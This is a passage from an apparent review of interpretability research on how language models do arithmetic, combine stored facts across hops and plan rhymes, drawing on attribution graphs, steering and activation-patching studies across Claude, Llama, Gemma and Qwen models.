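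The best evidence that the accounts overlap comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" They found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that help compute all of these answers.

Each neuron's activity repeats as the total increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes to the residual stream directions that represent a wave of the same period. The neurons thus follow simple rules, as in the bag of heuristics, and together build a representation from circles, as in the helix account. For example, one of the two neurons with a period of 2 responds to an even number plus an odd number, which gives an odd total. Removing only these two neurons shifted probability from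 the correct answer to the numbers next to it.

Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer instead only reduced it to 86%. Most of that smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, so the group of 28 is probably missing some neurons with long periods.

These neurons also show one way to combine two numbers without a separate lookup step. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron passes one weighted sum of its inputs through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the first input with one sum and the second input with the other. The parallelogram constraint assumes that a neuron only adds its inputs, so it does not apply to gated neurons in general. For example, if one factor is positive only for totals above 4.5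 and the other only for totals below 5.5, their product can pick out 5 in a single step. The lookup-table features in Haiku may therefore partly reflect its architecture, and other language models may not need them in the same form.

Two other papers support parts of this account. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) used interventions to identify separate circuits for different digit positions. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that addition errors often involve numbers whose embeddings do not encode their values properly. Changing these embeddings to match the pattern of the others improved the model's arithmetic, which is further evidence that the pattern matters to the computation.

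Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence, however. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, but the same waves appear in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. They also trained a simple classifier to identify a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 85 with a transformer's embeddings. It scored about 0 with those of an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger. The helix account is also supported by interventions, since Kantamneni and Tegmark patched helices into the models and Feucht and colleagues changed answers by altering the waves.

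### Comparison with the modular adder

Like Haiku, the toy model that adds with a modulus of 113 computes partial answers in parallel and combines them. In both models, each partial answer is consistent with many candidate sums, but only the correct sum is consistent with all the partial answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in the toy model as constructive interference between circles, and Ameisen and colleagues also use the term "constructive interference" for the paths in Haiku. Haiku's last-digit path also does modular addition, with a modulus of 10.

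In ordinary addition, 85 and 95 are different answers with the same last digit, so Haiku needs a path for the sum's rough size as well as one for its last digit. The toy model adds modulo 113, so its totals wrap around and it doesn't need the rough size.

The two models also use different periods. The toy model's frequencies vary with its random starting weights, whereas language models tend to use periods that suit decimal numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on addition alone and found that the way numbers are split into tokens affects which periods a model learns. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into groups of three, the embeddings encoded the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Each group has to be added modulo 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. When every number was a single token, the embeddings varied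 with the random starting weights and the training method, and did not encode these remainders. Models can also learn the same periods from ordinary text, through the words and other numbers that appear near each number.

The toy model is also trained on only one task, so it has no other task in which to reuse its circuit. Haiku encounters addition in code, tables and citations, so features that work in all of them are useful. Some of the apparent difference in mechanism could also come from the method, since attribution graphs could not explain any multiplication that Haiku's attention heads perform.

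The month questions help to separate the effect of the task from the effect of training, because they require addition modulo 12. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, so it could in principle add angles as the toy model does. Feucht and colleagues found that, for "six months after August", it instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition neurons and converts 14 to February in later layers. When they transferred the intermediate result into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. A model trained on varied text can therefore reuse a general addition method on a modular task instead of learning the specialised one found in the toy model.

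## Factual recall in one and two steps

Many prompts depend on facts that a model stored in its weights during training. A model needs one such fact to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", but two to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", first the state and then its capital. The attribution graphs for both prompts contain parallel routes to the answer, and one of the routes in the Dallas graph skips the state.

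### Michael Jordan's sport

Ameisen and colleagues traced the Jordan prompt in their research model 18L, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main paths. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, which raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. In the other, the name activates features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

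Each path narrows the answer in a different way, like the rough-size and last-digit paths in addition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sport path adds 2 to the logit of every sport, while the name path adds 3 to "basketball" and "dunk" and subtracts 1 from "football". "Basketball" then gains 5, "dunk" gains 3 and "football" gains 1, so the two paths together favor "basketball" even though neither singles it out alone. Some features for the name and for "sport of" also affect the output through attention heads, without activating any later features.

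The name path starts from a mixed group of features. Some respond to "Michael", one in layer 1 already responds to the full name, and others respond to various celebrities. One is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues merged these features into one supernode, so a single box in the simplified graph covers a complicated set of mechanisms.

Suppressing either the name features or the sport features greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. Only the small effect of suppressing the name features on the sport features is evidence for separate paths. Suppressing the sport features could not have changed the name features, because "Jordan" comes before "sport" and earlier positions in a transformer take no input from later ones. Suppressing the basketball features between the name and the output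 also had a large effect on the answer, as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut. They grouped the most important features into supernodes, including these four:

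| Supernode | What its features do |
|---|---|
| "capital" | Respond to the word "capital" or to the same idea in several languages |
| "Texas" | Respond to various subjects connected with Texas, but not to one particular city |
| "say a capital" | Promote the names of state or national capitals |
| "say Austin" | Promote "Austin"; one of them responds to landmarks in central Texas |

The graph connects them as follows:

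- The "Dallas" features, with some help from features for "state", activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the logit of "Austin", both directly and by activating the "say Austin" features.
- The "Dallas" features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, without going through "Texas".

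The last step of the two-step route works much like the Jordan graph. "Texas" promotes outputs connected with Texas, "say a capital" promotes capitals, and both promote Austin.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that were not capitals. These results support the view that the model identifies the state separately from selecting a capital as the type of answer. They do not show how much of the answer comes from the shortcut, because suppressing "Dallas" weakens both the shortcut and the route through "Texas".

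### Swapping Texas for California

If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing its representation of Texas with that of another state should produce the other state's capital. To find a replacement, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph had the same form, with "California" and "say Sacramento" features in the corresponding places. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

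Swapping in another state is a more specific test than suppressing "Texas". Suppression could have disrupted the answer in many ways, but the swap produced the one city that the two-step account predicts. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut presumably still favoured Austin, but the injected state features outweighed it. Because the researchers set the strength of those features, the swap does not measure how much each route normally contributes.

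Other swaps also worked, but some needed a stronger injection. In those cases the injected features represented places other than US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt. The second step may therefore be partly specialised for states, rather than for finding capitals in general.

### A toy model that learned to combine facts

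Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied the same kind of problem in a model trained from scratch on artificial facts. They generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations, such as "wife" or "born in", and gave each entity 20 random facts that linked it to other entities. The model also had to learn a rule for combining facts:

$$(h, r_1, b) \text{ and } (b, r_2, t) \;\Rightarrow\; (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

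Here $h$ is the entity in the question, $b$ is the intermediate or "bridge" entity, $t$ is the answer, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the relations. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Researchers call each use of a fact a "hop", so "When was Barack's wife born?" is a two-hop question.

Wang and colleagues included all the single facts in the training data but left 5% of them out of its two-hop examples. In the main run, the training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for every fact in the remaining 95%, or about 274,000 in total.

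The eight-layer transformer fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the 95% of facts not set aside. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, another case of grokking. Its accuracy on questions built from the facts set aside was still zero after 2 million steps.

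To find the circuit, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation and so gives a score for every token. They also used activation patching to see which activations affected the prediction. For an input with the tokens "Barack", "wife" and "born in", the circuit would work like this:

1. The lower layers retrieve "Michelle", which appears at the position of "wife" by layer 5.
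2. At the position of "born in", the lower layers keep the relation available until layer 5.
3. The upper layers combine "Michelle" with "born in" and retrieve 1964.

The bridge entity was already present at layer 5 when the model had just fitted the training data, but it had little effect on the answer. That effect grew greatly during grokking. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model first memorised direct associations between the three input tokens and the answer, and only later learned to use the bridge entity.

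They explain the change by counting stored facts. With 7.2 two-hop examples per single fact, a model that memorises everything must store 8.2 facts for each single fact. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Weight decay favours the circuit because it stores fewer facts. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay sped up the change, and so did a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts at the same ratio made no difference.

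The need for two copies also explains why the model failed on the facts set aside. If "Michelle was born in 1964" never served as a second hop in training, nothing in training would have led the model to store it in the upper layers. The lower layers could still retrieve "Michelle", but the upper layers would have no birth year to retrieve. Wang and colleagues suggest letting layers share memory, for instance by running the same layers repeatedly. The toy model did generalise to set-aside facts when comparing two entities, a task it solved with a differently arranged circuit.

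Haiku's route through Texas has the same basic form as the toy circuit, since both models represent the bridge entity and then use it to find the answer. Haiku also had a direct route on the same prompt, while the toy model moved from direct associations to a two-step circuit during training. Haiku learned from ordinary text, in which some pairs of facts often occur together and others hardly ever do, so both routes were useful to learn.

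### The position and order of the steps

Where a model combines facts depends partly on word order. In the toy model's input, the first entity and relation came before the second relation, so the model could find the bridge early. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" a named person. The name comes last in these questions, so no earlier position can represent the bridge entities. Only the final position before the answer consistently represented all four entities in the chain. Interventions showed that shallower layers handled the earlier hops and deeper layers the later ones. The models needed a lot of training data to learn this.

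*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a transition between the two hops at layer 5 of a model trained on two-hop questions. In large language models, the hops do not always occur in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenged the assumption that each hop has its own place in the sequence of layers, and found that models can recall the knowledge for a later hop directly.

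A model can form a direct route without memorising the complete question. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) trained language models on single facts, then tested them on prompts with a missing relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which omits the word "author". The models still linked the novel to its author's birthplace. The paper attributes this to an association between each entity and itself, learned in pretraining, which lets two separately learned facts connect. Some shortcuts in attribution graphs could arise this way, and others could come from the method, since a cross-layer transcoder can flatten several steps into one.

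### How often models combine two facts

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt as a clear introductory example, so it is weak evidence of how common two-step recall is. Early research was discouraging. Wang and colleagues describe a "compositionality gap", the share of cases in which a model knows both facts but fails to combine them. In the studies they cite, this gap did not shrink as models grew. Yang and colleagues (2024) found substantial evidence that language models perform the first hop, but not that they perform the second. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that models often retrieve the bridge entity without using it in their higher layers.

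In such studies, a model can answer correctly through a shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This fits the toy model's failure on facts that appeared only on their own in its training data, though the fine-tuning experiment does not show whether the cause is the same.

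More recent models combine facts more often, with large differences between them. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

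Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models are not always better at this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since answered some questions with four or five hops in informal tests. It runs some of its layers repeatedly, much as Wang and colleagues recommended, but it is unclear whether this explains the improvement.

*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) separated the difficulty of combining facts from that of recalling them. It tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning turned off. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, the models were right at least 94% of the time for up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though they knew every fact involved. This suggests that recall is a major obstacle,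 but the models sometimes failed to combine supplied facts too. On artificial graphs, they almost always named a neighbour of the starting point but named a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens. Each test prompt gave three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and a question. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing, though the 8-billion-parameter transformers alone showed the first signs of the ability.

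### The Dallas graph in a smaller model

Google's Gemma-2 2B is much smaller than those transformers, yet it can name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma's attribution graph for a similar Dallas prompt has both a route through "Texas" features and shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Combining a two-step route with a shortcut therefore does not require a production model. The contrast with the birth-year test probably comes from the task, since facts about state capitals may appear thousands of times in training data.

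Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, checked whether the Dallas graph was typical. They wrote 100 questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the bridge and 50 with a country, and built a graph for each in Gemma-2 2B. To avoid grouping the features by hand, they had the language model GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into supernodes. It produced a supernode for the correct bridge in 97 of the 100 graphs, and the researchers found features for the bridge in two of the other three by inspecting them. *ADAG* (2026), which builds graphs from raw neurons, also found groups for state names and capitals on the Dallas prompt.

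Patel and colleagues then set the bridge features to zero or doubled them. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. The bridge can therefore be present and favour the right answer even when the model fails, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that the second hop is weaker. However, all 100 questions asked for a capital, so the result does not show how often Gemma uses a bridge for other facts. A bridge supernode can also appear in a graph where the answer comes mostly from a shortcut.

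### Intermediate steps in later Claude models

Anthropic tested a wider range of two-hop questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using three later models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Instead of attribution graphs, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream $h$ on the final layer:

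$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Combined with the model's output weights, $J_\ell$ gives each token a vector in layer $\ell$ that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. A token's vector can be active in the middle of a computation even if the model never outputs the token.

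The lens detected "spider" in the intermediate layers for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The researchers then swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged. For example, strengths of 4 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would become 0.5 and 4. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

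They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each bridge with a randomly chosen one of the same kind, such as one animal with another. The model's top choice became the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures measure how often changing the bridge redirects the answer, whereas Redwood Research measured how often models answer correctly. The other swaps may have failed because the model used shortcuts or because the lens captured the bridge imperfectly.

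The "spider" vector might also have already contained some of the answer, 8. If so, swapping the bridge and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the bridge before it has computed the answer.

The researchers also looked for the bridge without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same entity in different ways. They then split each average into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. On 90 two-hop questions, swapping the lens part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, although that part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the bridge's lens vectors at their original strengths.

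In a related test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the intervention raised this to 101, and some replacements in the Dallas experiments also needed a stronger intervention. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens represents them badly.

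Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Removing them over the widest range reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions but fell sharply on open-ended trivia, so the effect does not depend only on whether a question requires one fact or two. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

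## Planning the rhyme in a couplet

In the Claude 3.5 Haiku examples so far, researchers traced how the model produced the answer that came next. A rhyme depends on the last word of a line the model has not yet written. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

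The model could have improvised, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have planned, choosing an ending such as "rabbit" before starting the line and then writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning both making "rabbit" more likely at the last word, much as the name and sport paths both make "basketball" more likely.

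### Candidate words at the line break

The attribution graph for "rabbit" has an important group of features at the line break before the second line. Features at "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound, and these activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features have positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next token. Other features promote parts of possible endings, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

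To test whether the line break matters, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. This changed the final word only at the line break. If the model had improvised the rhyme, the intervention should have worked near the end of the second line instead. The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, so the model seems to represent a planned word with the same features as a word it has read.

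The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break activate features for comparisons, which promote "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used the other candidate and called the hunger "a powerful habit", with no comparison.

Researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with a line ending in "night", but with the "green" feature injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the planned word can override the rhyme. One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", which suggests the feature also carries some of the word's meaning.

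The 70% figure measures how well the model follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may sometimes improvise.

### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026), Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions on an internal representation. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output a particular word or concept more than one token later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions, since they affect the last word and the choice of "like".

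A model can plan forward, preparing a word it will write later, without planning backward, which means using that word to choose the words leading up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model might already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from saying "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't help produce "is".

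Both conditions concern causes because information about a future word can be present without having any effect. For example, if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could predict many tokens ahead even though the model plans nothing. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in short stories. Probes could often predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence, most accurately for Llama-3 8B and two of the Qwen-3 models. But when they replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that led to a different animal, the models wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time.

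### The carrot couplet in Gemma-2-2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test. They look for an early feature that promotes a specific later word, then suppress it. They count the feature as a plan only if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that token and the later word, and makes the later word disappear.

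Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the final token, where they combined with features for the sound and for compulsion, such as "had to grab". This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues expected in Haiku.

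The same model did pass the test on some programming problems. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, written "x[1]" in Python. While the model was predicting the comma after the name of the list, a feature already promoted the later "1". Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket and leave out the sorting rule. The earliest such feature was in the model's first layer, where the tokens a feature promotes are a poor guide to what it represents, so this evidence is weaker than that from Haiku. Still, it suggests that a model may plan on one task and improvise on another.

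### Choosing "a" or "an"

The shortest plan has only one word before the planned word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All five usually got "a" right. The two smallest never chose "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model chose it correctly more than 80% of the time.

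In the 14B model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting these planning features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" when "an" was correct, while multiplying them by five corrected many of its errors. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a".

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the effect could be so uneven. Suppose "a" has a default logit of 4 and "an" has 2, and a planned noun adds 3 to the logit of the article it needs. The probabilities below consider only these two words.

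| Planned noun | Probability of the correct article with the plan | Without the plan |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 73% | 12% |
| teacher | 99% | 88% |

The model needs the plan mainly when the correct article is the less common one.

The researchers repeated the interventions while holding all the other features constant, to test whether the "accountant" features raised the logit of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. The effects were much weaker, so the plan works largely through intermediate features.

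Smaller models failed even when they could produce the answer. On another task, completing sentences about animals leaving a group, some wrote "there are 1 dog", with the correct number after the wrong verb. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features on the "an" examples they got wrong than on those they got right.

### A circuit that looks back for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound. One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed," followed by "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The graphs for the larger models show a process with little planning at the start of the second line:

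1. At the end of the first line, some features represent the end of a line of poetry and others the sound "-ayed".
2. The model writes the first part of the second line with little influence from the rhyme.
3. As the line nears its end, other features become active that signal this.
4. These features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme features from there.
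5. The rhyme features stay active until the model outputs a rhyming word, and end-of-line features then stop the line.

Because the graphs hold attention fixed, the researchers tested step 4 by intervening on the models. When they amplified the near-end features early in the second line, most models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets the models had previously completed correctly. Redirecting the five attention heads that responded most to this suppression also reduced rhyming, but by less.

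The rhyme features at the end of the first line control the later rhyme. When the researchers suppressed them and injected the rhyme features from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

Backward planning would also require a model to choose earlier words that prepare for the rhyme. The researchers took the lines the models had written with and without the injected rhyme, removed the last word of each, and had the models complete them. With the new rhyme injected, a model was about equally likely to produce it after either version of the line. Without the injection, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even when completing a line they had written with the new rhyme injected. The injection had changed the middle of the line, but those changes did not clearly make the new rhyme more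 likely.

A few of the 14B model's graphs contained plans for short phrases. For instance, a feature promoting "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers amplified features like this while the models continued ordinary children's stories. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations were coherent, contained the promoted word and had context that fit it, such as "a recurring dream".

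### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and call implicit planning universal among them. They used no transcoders. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with each rhyme and calculated a steering vector:

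$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations for the old and new rhymes. The researchers added $s$ at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second line.

Most of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", the line changed from the third word onwards, to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

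To test whether such changes prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the remaining words favour an ending with the right sound, the model should produce one even without the first line to rhyme with. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

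The method also worked for articles. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" made the model use "a" more often and "an" less often. This test counts any shift in how often a model uses each article, which is a looser standard than in the Qwen-3 study, where the correct article had to be the top prediction.

In the open models, most plans seem to be for a sound rather than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, but changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Haiku's "rabbit" and "green" features, by contrast, specified particular words.

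### Where the rhyme information is

Haiku's plan for the rhyme was at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word the model would later write. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did better than one at the first word of the second line, so the line break held extra information about the rhyme.

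To find out whether the models use that information, the researchers replaced the activations at one position with those from a line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer.

| Model | Replacing the last word of the first line | Replacing the line break |
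|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The line break had a substantial effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma 3 27B. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the line break. The percentages come from only five pairs of lines, but the gap is too large for the small sample to matter much.

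In Gemma 3 27B, replacing activations at the last word of the first line, one layer at a time, changed the rhyme in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where replacing them at the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. In the smaller Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that read the rhyme from both positions while the model writes the second line.

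In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tested the line break in four smaller models with cross-layer transcoders. The models had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and Jacopin tried to repeat the experiment that had replaced "rabbit" with "green". When Jacopin injected a word at the line break, Gemma 2 2B wrote it as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. But the line didn't end with the injected rhyme more often than normal variation would explain. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out.", begins with the injected word and keeps the poem's original rhyme.

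Lindsey and colleagues found features by tracing back from an answer, while Jacopin chose features by the words they promote and so could have missed a plan held in a different kind of feature. To rule that out for Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced all of the model's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem whose preceding line ended in a different rhyme. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations differed between the two poems, so the line break held some information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

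Like Haiku, the production model Claude Opus 4.6 shows signs of planning a rhyme. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary text, and its descriptions showed the model planning to end a simple couplet with "rabbit". Like a successful probe, such a description is evidence that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

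### Do the studies disagree?

Most of the measurements are compatible. In open models that rhyme well, changing the activations at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and only a few models rely on the line break itself. The researchers differ mainly in what they count as planning.

The last word of the first line is part of the prompt, and it determines which words rhyme. A model that improvised the rhyme would still have to use that word, perhaps only when it reached the end of the second line. Changing the word's activations would then change the rhyme even without planning. Maar and colleagues, like Hanna and Ameisen, count a representation of the coming rhyme at the last word of the first line as forward planning. Ma and Rui say instead that such a model conditions on the rhyme word, and they look for a plan at the line break.

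The words in between are therefore better evidence. Maar and colleagues found that those words favour the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that they do. These conclusions conflict, perhaps because the two tests treated the first line differently. Maar and colleagues removed it, so even a weak preference for one sound could show up. The Qwen-3 test kept the first line, which strongly favoured the original rhyme and could have hidden a small effect of the words in between.

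The two tests may also detect plans of different lengths. If a model chooses "night" just in time to write "in the night", the words "in the" will make that ending more likely even after the first line is removed. The model would then pass the test used by Maar and colleagues without having planned the whole line. The late look-back and the short phrases in the Qwen-3 graphs fit this explanation, but nobody has run both tests on the same lines.

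Comparing models is also difficult because the same steering rule changes them by different amounts. Jacopin repeated the steering method and found that the vector's length varied from 4 in a Llama model to 116 in a Gemma model. With transcoder features, the best strength varied 25-fold between setups. Lindsey and colleagues did not report the strength they used in Haiku. A weak result can therefore come from a poorly chosen strength as well as from the lack of a plan.

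Haiku's couplet is the clearest case so far of a model choosing a specific word before a line begins and then writing towards it. Gemma 3 27B comes closest among the open models. It moves information about the rhyme to the line break, and its later words favour that rhyme, but it has weaker control over specific words.

### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

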